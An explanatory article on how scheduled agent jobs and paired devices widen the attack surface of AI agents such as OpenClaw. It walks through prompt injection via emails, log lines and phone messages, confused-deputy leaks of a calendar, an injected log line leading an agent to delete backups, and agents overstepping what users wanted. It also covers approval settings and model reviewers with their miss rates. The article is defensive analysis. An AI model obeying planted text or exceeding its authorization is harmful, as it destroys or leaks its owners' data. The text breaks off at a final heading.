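# Scheduled background jobs and connected devices as attack surface for autonomous AI agents

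## How agents come to run on schedules and command devices

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, runs them through tools, reads the results and continues. The tools are ordinary functions that do things like open a file, send an email or run a command on a computer. At first, people mostly typed a request and watched what happened. Many agents now also start work on a timer, with no user present, and some send commands to phones, cameras, servers and household equipment. Both abilities add to the agent's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider can influence a system, and both increase the damage an ordinary mistake can do. OpenClaw, a free and open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, has both abilities, and its documentation describes them in unusual detail.

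### The loop of model, tool and result

A language model by itself only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into action. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model writes back either an answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The program checks the arguments, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation record and sends the updated record to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes an answer. Checking whether last night's backup worked might take four or five rounds that nobody scripted in advance: list the backup folder, notice a file of odd size, open the log, compare it with the night before. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as alternating between reasoning and action, and notes that OpenClaw agents can also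 draft a whole plan before carrying it out.

A session is the running record of messages and tool results. The model decides what to do using only this record and the standing instructions that the program places at the top. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* specifies one run at a time for each session, so that two requests arriving together cannot scramble the record.

The user's request and the web page that a tool has just fetched both reach the model as text in that record. Developers can label the parts, and model makers train their models to respect the labels, but this learned separation sometimes fails. In a prompt injection, the model follows text in something the agent reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Wang and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarize a web page that contains hidden instructions to disclose other material from its session or to change the task. Emails,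 retrieved documents and tool output can carry such text too. If the model adopts the altered goal, that goal steers its later planning and tool calls as well as its immediate answer.

### The gateway and what it holds

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw under the name Warelay. After several more names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Two weeks later Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. By May it had more than 330,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Wang and colleagues. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 with easier installation and sessions that several people can share. The software changes from month to month, so any statement about its defaults applies only to the date it was written.

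The central program in an OpenClaw installation is the gateway, which runs continuously, holds the agent's sessions, schedules and credentials, and passes commands to devices. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single gateway process on each host machine, which maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and the other chat services people use to talk to the agent. The model often runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the gateway calls it when a decision is needed.

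Because sessions end or grow too long, the agent also keeps long-term memory in plain text files on disk. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, as of 23 November 2026, lists a file for the user's preferences, another for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated note for each day. The first two load at the start of a session. Anyone with access to the folder can open and edit these files, and the agent writes to them as it works.

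A scheduled job is a stored instruction that the gateway runs at a set time, at an interval or when an event occurs. OpenClaw's *Automations* (October 2026) lists events such as a request from an outside web service and the arrival of mail in a Gmail account. Some jobs never involve the model. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* (version of 7 September 2026) distinguishes jobs that start the full loop by sending the agent a message, jobs that run a fixed command or script, and jobs that only place a reminder in the agent's session. Unlike a fixed command, an agent job may do something different each time it runs, depending on what the model reads.

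The heartbeat is a periodic wake-up in which the agent checks for work without being asked. According to OpenClaw's documentation of 9 July 2026, it was on by default and ran every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. On each run, the default prompt has the model read a short checklist file, if one exists, and follow it. When nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway discards, so the user sees no trace of the run in the chat. Since the 9 July documentation, the project has rebuilt the heartbeat as a job that the gateway maintains.

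OpenClaw also schedules a recurring sweep, on by default in November 2026, that moves selected material from the daily notes into the long-term memory file. An installation can therefore run background work before its owner has created any jobs.

None of this requires a model that thinks continuously. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* explains that when an agent seems to have had an idea at three in the morning, usually a timer or some outside event has triggered a normal turn.

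### A small office

Consider an office of a dozen people with one OpenClaw gateway, on a computer in the back room. It has three jobs.

The first checks the shared inbox every 30 minutes, following an instruction in the heartbeat's checklist to look for urgent messages. Heartbeats run by default in the agent's main session, where the office manager also chats with the agent, so mail the agent reads in the background can still be in its context when she next asks a question. This is also expensive. According to OpenClaw's July figures, a heartbeat with the full conversation history uses around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for one that starts fresh. The July default did not send heartbeat messages to any outside chat service, but the office has changed that setting so that alerts reach the manager's phone.

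The second job writes a summary of overnight news every weekday morning. The agent offered to make it a routine after the manager had asked for the same summary several days running. OpenClaw's *How automations work* (24 October 2026) describes the process. The model detects the repetition from the conversation, checks that no such job exists, and restates the schedule and the task in plain words. Once the user confirms, the agent creates the job, runs it immediately as a visible test, and removes it if the test fails. A job created in a conversation stays tied to it by default. It runs separately, but it reads a limited stretch from the end of that conversation and posts its result there.

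The third is a nightly backup check, which the office's technician created at the command line. Because it has no conversation to attach to, it becomes an isolated run, which is a scheduled run that starts with a fresh session instead of sharing the user's conversation.

The office has also paired the gateway with four nodes, which are devices that carry out commands such as reading a location or running a program. The nodes are the manager's phone, a laptop, a build server (which compiles the company's software and, here, also stores its backups), and a small screenless computer that controls the heating and the front door lock.

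### One night's run

The backup check starts as a row in a database on the gateway's disk. The row holds the scheduled time (02:00), a message telling the agent to confirm that last night's backup on the build server finished and is of normal size, the list of tools the run may use, and where to send the result. The database survives a gateway restart. The gateway also runs the timer, so nothing runs if the gateway is off at 02:00. When it comes back, OpenClaw reschedules an overdue agent job instead of starting it during start-up.

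At 02:00 the gateway opens a new session for the job. OpenClaw carries over a few preferences, such as a choice of model, but not the conversation or chat routing from earlier runs. Memory files load when a session starts, and a separate option lets a job skip the files in the agent's workspace, so an isolated run probably reads them by default. If so, a wrong or malicious line in the memory file reaches the 02:00 run even though the manager's chat does not.

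The gateway then sends the model the instructions and the job's message, and the loop begins. This is an unattended run, meaning that no person is present to see or approve actions. OpenClaw therefore requires the model's final reply to be the finished result, not a plan or a question. If the model stops early and says it is still working, but no helper process is still busy, the gateway prompts it once more for the result. In October 2026, the scheduler stopped an isolated run of this kind after 60 minutes by default, a fixed command after ten, and a script after five.

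When the model finishes, the gateway records the run in a history and, depending on the job, sends the result to a chat channel, to another web service or nowhere. If the model finds nothing to do, it can return a marker that suppresses the message, so the technician may see nothing after an uneventful night.

### One command to a device

The backup files are on the build server, so the model has to reach another machine during that run. Software on the build server had already opened a network connection to the gateway, identified the machine as a node and declared which capabilities and commands it offers. OpenClaw's *Nodes* (version of 18 November 2026) lists families of commands for the camera, device data, notifications and the operating system. Permission rules at the gateway and on the device determine which of these a given node will accept.

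The model writes a tool call for a directory listing on the build server. It has no connection to the server and only produces the text of the call. The gateway checks the call against the tool's definition and the rules, then forwards the command over the open connection using the node.invoke function. The node runs the program and returns the output, which the gateway adds to the session for the model to read on the next round. If the node refuses the command, it returns a structured error. OpenClaw's scheduler recognises such errors and does not record the run as a success, even if the model's final message reports success.

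OpenClaw calls nodes "peripherals, not gateways", meaning that chat messages arrive at the gateway and the node waits for commands. Some nodes also host their own agent sessions or offer extra tools. The same route serves the other three devices in the office. It carries both requests for the phone's location and instructions to the control program that operates the front-door lock. Both are sent as a named command with some arguments and return some data, even though the lock instruction opens the building rather than just reading information.

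The agent also reads the data that comes back, such as file names and log lines, and an outsider who can choose that text can inject instructions through it, just as they could through a web page.

### The same pattern in other products

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, has nearly the same parts under nearly the same names. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes a gateway that checks for due jobs every 60 seconds and runs each in an isolated session. Users can set up a job by asking for it in ordinary language, and a job can also be a script that runs without a model. By default, a scheduled run cannot create, edit or remove other jobs unless the owner allows it in the settings. Nous Research adopted this rule to prevent runaway scheduling loops.

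Hermes also has a heartbeat, but the user has to request it. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a command that gives the current conversation one recurring instruction, such as checking a deployment every ten minutes, which runs whenever the conversation is idle. Nous Research credits the idea to another product, Prime-Agent. Hermes thus offers both a shared conversation and a fresh session, and the user chooses between them by picking a command. OpenClaw's documentation also covers scheduled jobs that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, creates.

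An agent does not need its own scheduler to run on a schedule. Unix-like operating systems have long included cron, a timer that can start any command at a set time, and OpenClaw gives advice for people who prefer to launch its agent that way. Cron can also run any other agent that starts from a command line and can finish without a person at the keyboard, even if its makers did not design it for unattended use.

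## What counts as extra attack surface

An outsider rarely gets into an agent's system through old conversation logs. An attacker reads the logs after getting in another way, so deleting them would not close any entry point. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) nonetheless describes the logs that OpenClaw keeps on disk as a large attack surface for disclosing information. Writers on agent security often stretch the term "attack surface" like this to cover everything that could go wrong.

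### Ways in, reach and time

In the office with the back-room gateway, the attack surface includes the shared inbox, the news pages and the file names on the build server, because outsiders can control some of the text in each. Some attacks do not go through the model's input. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack an OpenClaw agent on the user's computer during ordinary browsing, without the user taking any explicit action.

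Reach is everything a failed or compromised run can read, change or trigger. For the inbox check, that might be the mail account, the agent's memory files and any action the four nodes will take on command. Exposure time is how long a fault or compromise lasts before someone or something stops it.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the manager blocks mail from strangers, she closes one way in, but a run that goes wrong for some other reason can still unlock the front door. Disconnecting the lock controller would prevent that but leave the inbox as open as before. An alarm that wakes the technician might cut the exposure time from hours to minutes without changing either of the other two.

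Some time limits concern entry points rather than exposure time. Huang notes that the codes new contacts use to request access to an OpenClaw agent expire after an hour, which limits the time for guessing one. Exposure time starts only if a guess succeeds. Huang also lists a gap that does affect exposure time. As of February 2026, OpenClaw could not detect unusual behaviour while the agent was running.

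OpenClaw's security advice from September 2026 tells owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage this could do. None of these steps addresses how soon anyone would notice an attack.

Scheduling a task that people already did by hand creates more occasions for something to go wrong and increases exposure time because nobody is watching, but it usually adds no new entry point or tool. Event-triggered jobs, such as those using OpenClaw's Gmail trigger, are an exception because a stranger's email can start a run as well as influence one.

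Pairing a node mainly extends what the agent can act on. OpenClaw classes node commands as "operator-level remote execution", meaning they carry the authority of the person who runs the gateway. But a node can also expose the agent to text from outsiders. OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation lists commands that read an Android phone's notifications, text messages, calendar and latest photos, once the owner has enabled them. After the office pairs the manager's phone with these commands enabled, anyone who knows her number can send a text message that the agent may later read.

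### Why a schedule adds risk to an ordinary job

Suppose the manager used to ask the agent to check the inbox four times a day, and the heartbeat now does it instead. The job does nothing that she would not have requested herself. The argument that the risk has still gone up has four premises:

1. Any run that reads text from outside has some chance of a harmful outcome, whatever started it.
2. The timer starts runs that nobody would have started by hand.
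3. A person who has just asked for something is usually there when the answer comes and may notice that it is wrong, whereas nobody is there for a scheduled run.
4. A harmful run, or a series of them, can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed.

If all four hold, the expected damage rises even though the job's instructions and tools have not changed.

The premise about outside text is hard to dispute for an agent that reads mail. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, treats the conversion of ordinary language into tool calls "without human mediation" as the defining property of autonomous agents, and notes that their failures can change a system irreversibly, while a chatbot's would only produce wrong text. The premise does not apply to a scheduled job that runs a fixed command and reads nothing an outsider can influence. The premise that damage grows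 with time fits a slow leak of correspondence better than a single irreversible act, since noticing quickly does not bring back a file that has already been sent.

Some scheduled jobs add almost no attack surface, because they mainly change when the agent reads its inputs. If the manager would have run every message through the agent anyway, the heartbeat does not expose the model to any extra messages. A hostile email would have sat in the same inbox, and the manager's own request would have put it in front of the same model with the same permissions.

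The lack of an observer still matters. The manager may be chatting in the conversation where the heartbeat runs during the day, but nobody is there at night or on weekends. If a compromise starts at 18:00 on Friday and she returns at 08:00 on Monday, the exposure lasts 62 hours, enough for 124 heartbeats. Many of those may leave nothing in the chat she opens on Monday, although the transcript can still contain them, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* (May 2026). How much protection the schedule removes depends on how closely she was watching before, since she may not have caught much if she only skimmed summaries between phone calls.

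Predictable timing is a weaker reason to count scheduled jobs as extra attack surface. In April 2026, OpenClaw delayed jobs set for the top of every hour by up to five minutes to keep many gateways from starting work at once. The delay was the same every time for a given job, but a job set for one particular hour, like the 02:00 backup check, started exactly on time. Anthropic's desktop app also delays each scheduled task by a few minutes, always by the same amount. An outsider who learns when a job runs can therefore expect it to run at that time again. This hardly helps an attacker who sends email, because the message waits until the agent reads it. It helps more if the attacker can alter a web page only briefly or wants the office to be empty.

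A schedule can also reduce risk. Without the nightly check, a failed backup might go unnoticed until somebody needs it. The schedule is worth having if this benefit outweighs the risk it adds.

### Forty-eight runs a day

The remaining reply to the objection is that scheduled jobs repeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* (November 2026), setup creates a single heartbeat job, which the owner can edit or delete. It runs every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, unless the model provider supplies a different starting interval.

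Let p be the chance that a single run has a harmful outcome. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful outcome is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1%, this comes to about 4.7% for one day's 48 runs and about 76% for the 1,440 runs in 30 days. The 0.1% is invented, and another value would give a very different answer.

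The figure of 48 runs a day is also a maximum, because the job waits until the conversation is idle, skips a run if the owner has deliberately left its checklist empty, and can be limited to set hours. One of OpenClaw's examples uses the hours 09:00 to 22:00, which would allow 26 runs a day and lower the 30-day figure to 54%. Anthropic's form for custom schedules does not accept schedules more frequent than once an hour, but a user can set one by asking Claude, the company's model.

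A bigger problem is that the runs are not independent, because the same model tends to react the same way to the same message. If the model ignores a hostile email at 9:00, it will probably ignore it again at 9:30. An email that works will probably work the first time the model reads it.

At the opposite extreme, the outcome depends entirely on the day's mail, so all 48 runs on a given day go the same way. If one day in a thousand is bad, the chance of any harm is 0.1% in a day and about 3% in 30 days, far below 76%. The average number of harmful runs over 30 days is 1.44 under either assumption, but here the harm is rarer and more concentrated, with 48 bad runs on one day instead of single bad runs scattered across the month.

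Real deployments probably lie between these extremes. A message that fails in the morning can succeed later because models usually have some randomness in their answers, the conversation around the message changes from one heartbeat to the next, and the provider may replace the model. Even so, the number of distinct hostile inputs usually indicates the risk better than the number of runs. If three different hostile messages arrive in a month and each has a 30% chance of working on this model (another invented figure), the chance that at least one works is about 66%, whether the heartbeat runs 24 or 48 times a day. Measured attack rates, such as the rate of over 60% that Ge quotes from the InjecAgent test, are also per hostile input, so they cannot be used directly as p.

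This partly supports the objection about identical inputs. Running the heartbeat half as often would do little to stop a malicious email that works the first time the agent reads it. It would still reduce how many times a harmful action repeats before someone steps in, whether the cause is an attack or an honest mistake. If the agent misunderstands a standing instruction to chase late replies, for example, a customer could get the same reminder every half hour all weekend.

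### Counting what a job can command

A rough measure of reach is the number of job-command pairs, where each pair is a job and a command it may send to a particular device. If each of the office's four nodes accepts ten commands and all three jobs may send all of them, there are 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 pairs.

The jobs need far fewer. The inbox check needs two commands, one to read the calendar on the manager's phone and one to show a notification there. The news summary needs only the notification. The backup check needs three, to find a program on the build server, run it, and put a notice on the technician's laptop. Limiting each job to the commands it needs leaves six of the 120 pairs.

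The larger number is plausible. In September 2026, OpenClaw's gateway stored an unrestricted tool policy for a job when an operator created it without specifying its tools. A job created by the agent could use only the tools available in the conversation where the agent created it. The owner could give a job its own tool list, but the list named whole tools, such as the one that runs commands, so it was less detailed than a count of individual commands on individual devices.

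The count gives every command equal weight, but some commands can do far more harm than others. One shell command, which can start almost any program on a computer, can do more harm than a hundred readings of a phone's status. Suppose the laptop, the build server and the heating-and-lock computer all accept shell commands. Then nine of the 120 pairs involve a shell command, three for each job, compared with one of the six. That is a large reduction, but the one remaining shell pair could do more harm than the other five pairs together.

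OpenClaw's *Nodes CLI* (November 2026) requires administrator permission to approve a node that offers shell commands, and a lower permission for ordinary commands. The administrator requirement also applies to the command that finds where a program is installed. It does not apply to sending a text message from the phone, although a false message to a customer could easily do more harm than revealing a program's location.

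The count also leaves out what abilities can do in combination. Looking up a contact and sending a text are each modest abilities, but a run with both can write to everyone in the manager's contacts. A single command may also affect much more than the device that receives it. For example, a change on the build server could reach every customer who installs the next version of the company's software. The count covers only nodes, so it also excludes the mail account and the memory files on the gateway.

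### Compromise and failure

A compromise differs from a failure in that an attacker causes it. Ge's formal definition of a prompt injection requires at least one of the resulting tool calls to fall outside what the agent is authorized to do. If the agent makes the same unauthorized call without anyone having added text, that is a failure. Wang and colleagues likewise list errors in the model's reasoning alongside prompt injection and malicious add-ons as causes of unintended operations on the host computer.

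Many incidents are simple. OpenClaw describes the typical one as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The sender may be an attacker, or a colleague who did not realize what the request would cause.

An average error rate can be a reasonable guide to how often accidents will happen, but it is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can search for a weak point by trying many messages and keeping the one that works. Accidents and attacks also require different prevention. Blocking mail from strangers stops some attackers, but it does nothing about a badly worded instruction from the technician.

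In some cases nobody can tell a mistake from an attack at the time, because the model receives the same text and makes the same tool call either way. Suppose the 02:00 check finds a line in the build server's log saying that the disk is full and that older archives should be deleted before the next backup. The agent deletes six months of backups. The backup program may have written that line as advice for a human administrator, which would make the deletion a mistake, or someone with access to the server may have planted it as a prompt injection.

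A rule that this job may read backups but never delete them would prevent the loss in both cases, because it applies regardless of why the agent tried to delete them. The build server has to enforce the rule, for example by running the job under an account without permission to delete, because the shell command the job needs can delete files as easily as list them. The technician would still have to find out which case it was. Rewriting the job's instructions may be enough if the line was advice, but if someone planted it, that person can still write to the server and may try something the rule does not cover.

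## Acting when nobody is there to approve

If the build server runs the backup check under an account that cannot delete files, the check cannot delete the backups, even when nobody is awake. An approval is a decision by a person or a reviewing model to let a particular action proceed. It does not give the same protection by itself, because a reviewer has to be available to decide, and at 02:00 everyone who works in the office is asleep.

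### Whose authority a scheduled run uses

A scheduled run can involve the user who created the job, the agent with its standing passwords and access tokens, and an outsider whose message starts the run or appears in what the agent reads. The outsider has no rights in the office's systems. The user's rights matter mostly when she creates the job, because they limit what it may do later. When the job runs at 02:00, the agent uses its own credentials. The mail server receives a valid token and the build server receives a command from its paired gateway, but neither server has a way to check who prompted the action.

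OpenClaw limits the tools available to jobs that the agent creates. By default, it does not limit those available to an operator's jobs, so the news summary may have fewer tools than the backup check. The agent cannot add tools to a restricted job afterwards.

Fixed commands, by contrast, require administrator permission to create. The gateway then runs them as the administrator's own work, outside the approval prompts and command lists that restrict the agent. This is defensible because the administrator wrote the command in advance and no model makes any choices when it runs.

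Jobs that Codex creates through OpenClaw stay closer to their creator's authority. They can keep the creator's access to outside apps, but at each run OpenClaw checks that the account has not changed and limits access to what current policy allows. If someone has revoked an app, or the app needs a live approval, OpenClaw refuses access instead of trying other credentials. A job that relies only on the agent's standing credentials has no comparable link to a person and may keep running after its creator has left the company.

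### The confused deputy in the inbox

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. The inbox check could easily become one. A stranger cannot open the manager's calendar, but he can send her an email that looks like a note from the accountant and asks for next month's appointments. If the agent is allowed to read the calendar and answer mail, it can reply with the appointments, and every access check passes because the agent is allowed to take each step. A stronger password would not help because the stranger never logs in.

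Keeping track of who asked for what would help, but this is difficult when the manager's instruction and the stranger's email both reach the model as text in one session. OpenClaw makes a partial distinction based on what starts a run. In an ordinary scheduled run, it gives the model two pieces of guidance: the job's own instructions take priority if they deliberately call for a question or a plan, and the model may remove a job nobody needs any more. It omits both when an outside message starts the run. This changes what the model reads but does not by itself remove any tool or credential. The office's inbox check would still get the full guidance because a timer starts it, even though strangers write much of what it reads.

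Asking a person for approval can clear up the confusion. A manager who is prompted to approve sending her appointments to an unfamiliar address will know that she never requested it. But OpenClaw's main approval system covers commands that run on a computer, so an agent that replies through a mail tool may not trigger a prompt. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (version of 25 November 2026) describes these approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution and warns that they do not separate one user's authority from another's.

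### When nobody answers

Software that needs an approval and cannot get one has four options. It can refuse, fall back to an allowlist (a list of permitted commands, with everything else refused), proceed anyway, or wait. OpenClaw controls the choice with three settings:

- `security` determines which commands may run on the gateway machine or a node. The value `deny` blocks them all, `allowlist` permits only listed commands, and `full` requires no match with a list.
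- `ask` determines when a prompt appears: never (`off`), when a command is not on the list (`on-miss`), or every time (`always`).
- `askFallback` applies when a prompt is necessary but no app can show it, or when the prompt times out. Its values are `deny`, `allowlist` and `full`.

The fallback matters only if the other two settings produce a prompt. With `security` at `full` and `ask` at `off`, OpenClaw does not ordinarily ask for approval, so setting the fallback to `deny` has no effect. An owner who checks only the fallback could easily think the night jobs are more tightly controlled than they are.

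When a scheduled run on the gateway machine needs approval, OpenClaw shows the request in its control page and its phone and Mac apps, but not in chat, where it might reappear at every run. If the control page or one of the apps is connected, the run waits for an answer. Otherwise, OpenClaw refuses the request immediately and returns an error message with instructions for changing the policy. So if the technician goes to sleep with the control page open, a request that would have been refused immediately can instead wait until the prompt expires and the fallback applies.

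The technician can avoid the nightly question by choosing "Always allow" the first time. OpenClaw then creates a standing grant that lets later runs of that job execute the same command without asking. The grant lasts until someone revokes it or substantially edits the job, or until it expires, if the owner has set an expiry. It doesn't apply if the command, its working folder or its environment differs by even one byte, so it suits a job that repeats exactly. A model might put the date in the command or list the folder slightly differently each night, and OpenClaw would then ask again.

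The backup check cannot use a standing grant, because its commands run on the build server, which is a node. As of November 2026, OpenClaw showed no approval requests for commands that scheduled jobs send to nodes, and offered no standing grants for them. The outcome of these commands depends on settings the owner made beforehand.

### How OpenClaw's defaults moved

OpenClaw changed these defaults twice in 2026.

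| Documentation | `security` | `ask` | `askFallback` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | `deny` in an example | `on-miss` in an example | `deny` |
| 17 April | `full` | `off` | `full` |
| Version 2026.5.7 | `full` | `off` | `full` in one passage, `deny` in another |
| 25 November | `full` | `off` | `deny` |

For January, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) states a default only for the fallback. The strict values for the other two settings come from a sample file, so new installations may not have used them. By 17 April, OpenClaw described execution without prompts, which it nicknamed YOLO mode, as the new default on host machines. Version 2026.5.7 kept that default, although the same page also gave refusal as the fallback. OpenClaw resolved the contradiction in favour of refusal in version 2026.6.9. By July, according to OpenClaw, unanswered prompts counted as permission only if the owner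 explicitly chose that setting.

The return to refusal had limited effect because, in November, commands on the gateway machine and on nodes still ran without ordinary approval prompts by default. Only a sandbox, which limits what a program can access, started with `security` set to `deny`. Under the default settings, the 02:00 run could therefore execute any command the model wrote, if the job had the command tool and the node accepted such commands.

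### Instructions for running alone

OpenClaw also gives the model instructions for working without a user, called the unattended run contract. The contract requires a finished result and a plain statement of any failure, and it specifies that no one is present to clarify or approve. The scheduler handles retries and alerts. The contract keeps a job from stopping at 02:00 with a question nobody will read. It grants no permission, though, and it may lead the model to guess. If the technician's instruction were to "check the backups and tidy up", the model could not ask what she meant by tidying up, so it would have to choose an interpretation or report that it could not choose one.

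A scheduler that relies on the model's reply may count a refused command as a success if the model politely explains the refusal. OpenClaw also checks for the node's error. Nous Research's Hermes lets the model put a failure marker alone on the first line of its answer, which makes the scheduler record a failed run and send a notice. Hermes also checks a job's configuration before calling the model. If a required password or tool server is missing, it blocks the run and sends one alert. If it cannot read the general tool settings for scheduled work, it fails the run instead of supplying every tool.

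Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the user choose how much it does without asking for approval. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the `dontAsk` mode runs only tools the user has approved in advance, and Anthropic recommends it for locked-down scripts. The `bypassPermissions` mode runs almost everything, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. In this mode, rules that forbid a tool still apply, and an unattended command-line run refuses the few actions that would still prompt the user for approval.

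Anthropic's schedulers differ in how they handle approval. Users can choose a permission mode for a task that runs on their own computer, and if they don't, the task uses their existing settings. They can't choose one for tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud. In May 2026, Anthropic described cloud tasks as running without any approval prompts, but its later documentation refers to runs that stop and wait for the user.

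OpenCrons (2026), an independent open-source scheduler, runs every Claude Code job in `bypassPermissions` mode. Its first alpha version, from 21 February, used no sandbox, so a job had all the access of the user's own account. The project warned about this and concluded that "the prompt is the security boundary". A carefully worded prompt may be enough for a job that reads only its owner's files, but it offers little protection for the inbox job, because a stranger's email enters the same session as the prompt. OpenCrons does let the owner forbid particular tools, and it kills a job after 300 seconds by default, so a bad run has less time to do damage.

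### A model as the reviewer

A second model can decide some of the approval requests that would otherwise go to a sleeping person. OpenClaw offers this as auto mode, which the owner has to turn on. According to OpenClaw's *Permission modes* (27 November 2026), commands on the allowlist run directly, and most others go to the reviewing model. The reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command to run once, refuse it and tell the agent why, or ask a person. The decision also goes to a person if the review fails or if the reviewer refuses three times in a row on the gateway machine.

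Codex has a similar reviewer, which OpenAI calls Auto-review and OpenClaw calls Guardian. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it, such as reaching a blocked network address. After a refusal, Codex has to either find a safer way to continue or stop and ask the user.

The reviewers receive different evidence, which affects how well they can catch a confused deputy. When OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced auto mode, the reviewer received the command, its working folder, the machine and some technical details, but not the conversation. It could recognize a dangerous command but could not tell whether the manager had asked for it. Codex's reviewer receives a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages and tool output, so planted text may reach it too. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's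 messages and the agent's tool calls, without the tool output or the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this keeps hostile text away from the reviewer and prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision.

Both companies have published error rates. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the reviewer's answers with those of 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited the testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Codex's reviewer on artificial cases. An independent test,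 summarized in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, used 128 server-administration scenarios with ambiguous permission.

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, the testers' dangerous commands | 11% (people missed 86%) | Anthropic |
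| Codex, artificial overeager actions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex, artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code, ambiguous permissions | 81% | Machine Heart |

The rates differ mainly because the tests require different judgements. The 0.7% rate is for running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletion and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted, and many of the risky changes were file edits that Claude Code allows without sending them to the reviewer.

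Unclear permission is likely to be common in scheduled work. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorized it. A scheduled job may run for months on one short instruction, with no user there to correct an overly broad reading of it. The published tests mostly cover coding and server administration, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a reviewer would handle the office's inbox.

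False alarms also matter at night. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If the backup check made five reviewed calls a night and the errors were independent, it would be wrongly blocked on about 2% of nights, or seven nights a year. As with repeated heartbeats, the errors are unlikely to be independent, so a given job would probably be wrongly blocked on many nights or almost none. A false block doesn't necessarily end the run, because the agent can try another approach.

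If the reviewer refers a command to a person and nobody answers, OpenClaw applies the fallback. The value `full` used to let the command run. By November it no longer overrode an allowlist, and auto mode relies on one, so a command that the reviewer could not confidently approve should not run when nobody answers. Claude Code hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if it is running without a user interface. Codex interrupts its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Its reviewer works only when Codex is allowed to ask for approval, so an owner who turns off approval requests to keep a night job from hanging also turns off the reviewer.

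### The backup check under both policies

People who favour permitting by default can point out that approval prompts protect less than they appear to. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Its paid testers stopped 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from tired reviewers.

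Refusals can also lead owners to remove limits. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. If the backup check fails three nights in a row, the technician may well allow something just as broad.

But the evidence about careless clicking concerns people who answer prompts. Automatically refusing a command at 02:00, when nobody is there to approve it, does not depend on anyone's attention. The studies are a reason to ask people fewer questions, but they are little help in deciding whether an unreviewed command should run.

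On an ordinary night with the November defaults, the model running the backup check lists the folder, reads the log and reports that the backup is complete. If the log contains an instruction to delete old archives, the same settings let the model delete them, unless the server account lacks permission. The scheduled job can do anything that the account running the node software can do, which may be much more than the technician meant to allow for a backup check.

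If the technician sets the build server to `allowlist` with refusal as the fallback, the deletion fails. The backup check also fails on any night when the model uses a harmless command that is not on the list. This does little harm, because another program makes the backup and the office only goes without confirmation for a night. The harm is greater if nobody receives the failure notice and the backups stop working during the same weeks.

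She can prevent most of these failures by testing the job during the day and listing the commands it needs. She has to restrict the commands' arguments as well as the program names, since `find`, which locates files, can also delete them. OpenClaw keeps one list per agent. If the same agent runs the backup check and the inbox check, the inbox check can use any command she permits for the backup check, as long as it has the command tool. Permission lists for single jobs can narrow this access further.

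The list also removes part of the reason for using a model. If she knows every command in advance, a fixed script can do the checking, and the model can explain the result. If she does not, some night the job will need a command that is not on the list, such as when the backup folder has moved. A reviewing model could allow a harmless search for the new location, and an account that cannot delete archives would limit the damage if the reviewer made a mistake.

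If the job makes the backup instead of checking it, a refusal could lose a day's data. A fixed command is better there because it needs no approval at night and log lines can't change what it does. For the check, refusing is the safer default. OpenClaw recommends running commands without approval prompts for trusted local automation and for runs inside an external sandbox, but a build server that holds the company's backups and reads log lines from elsewhere fits neither description well.

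## How background reading changes later answers

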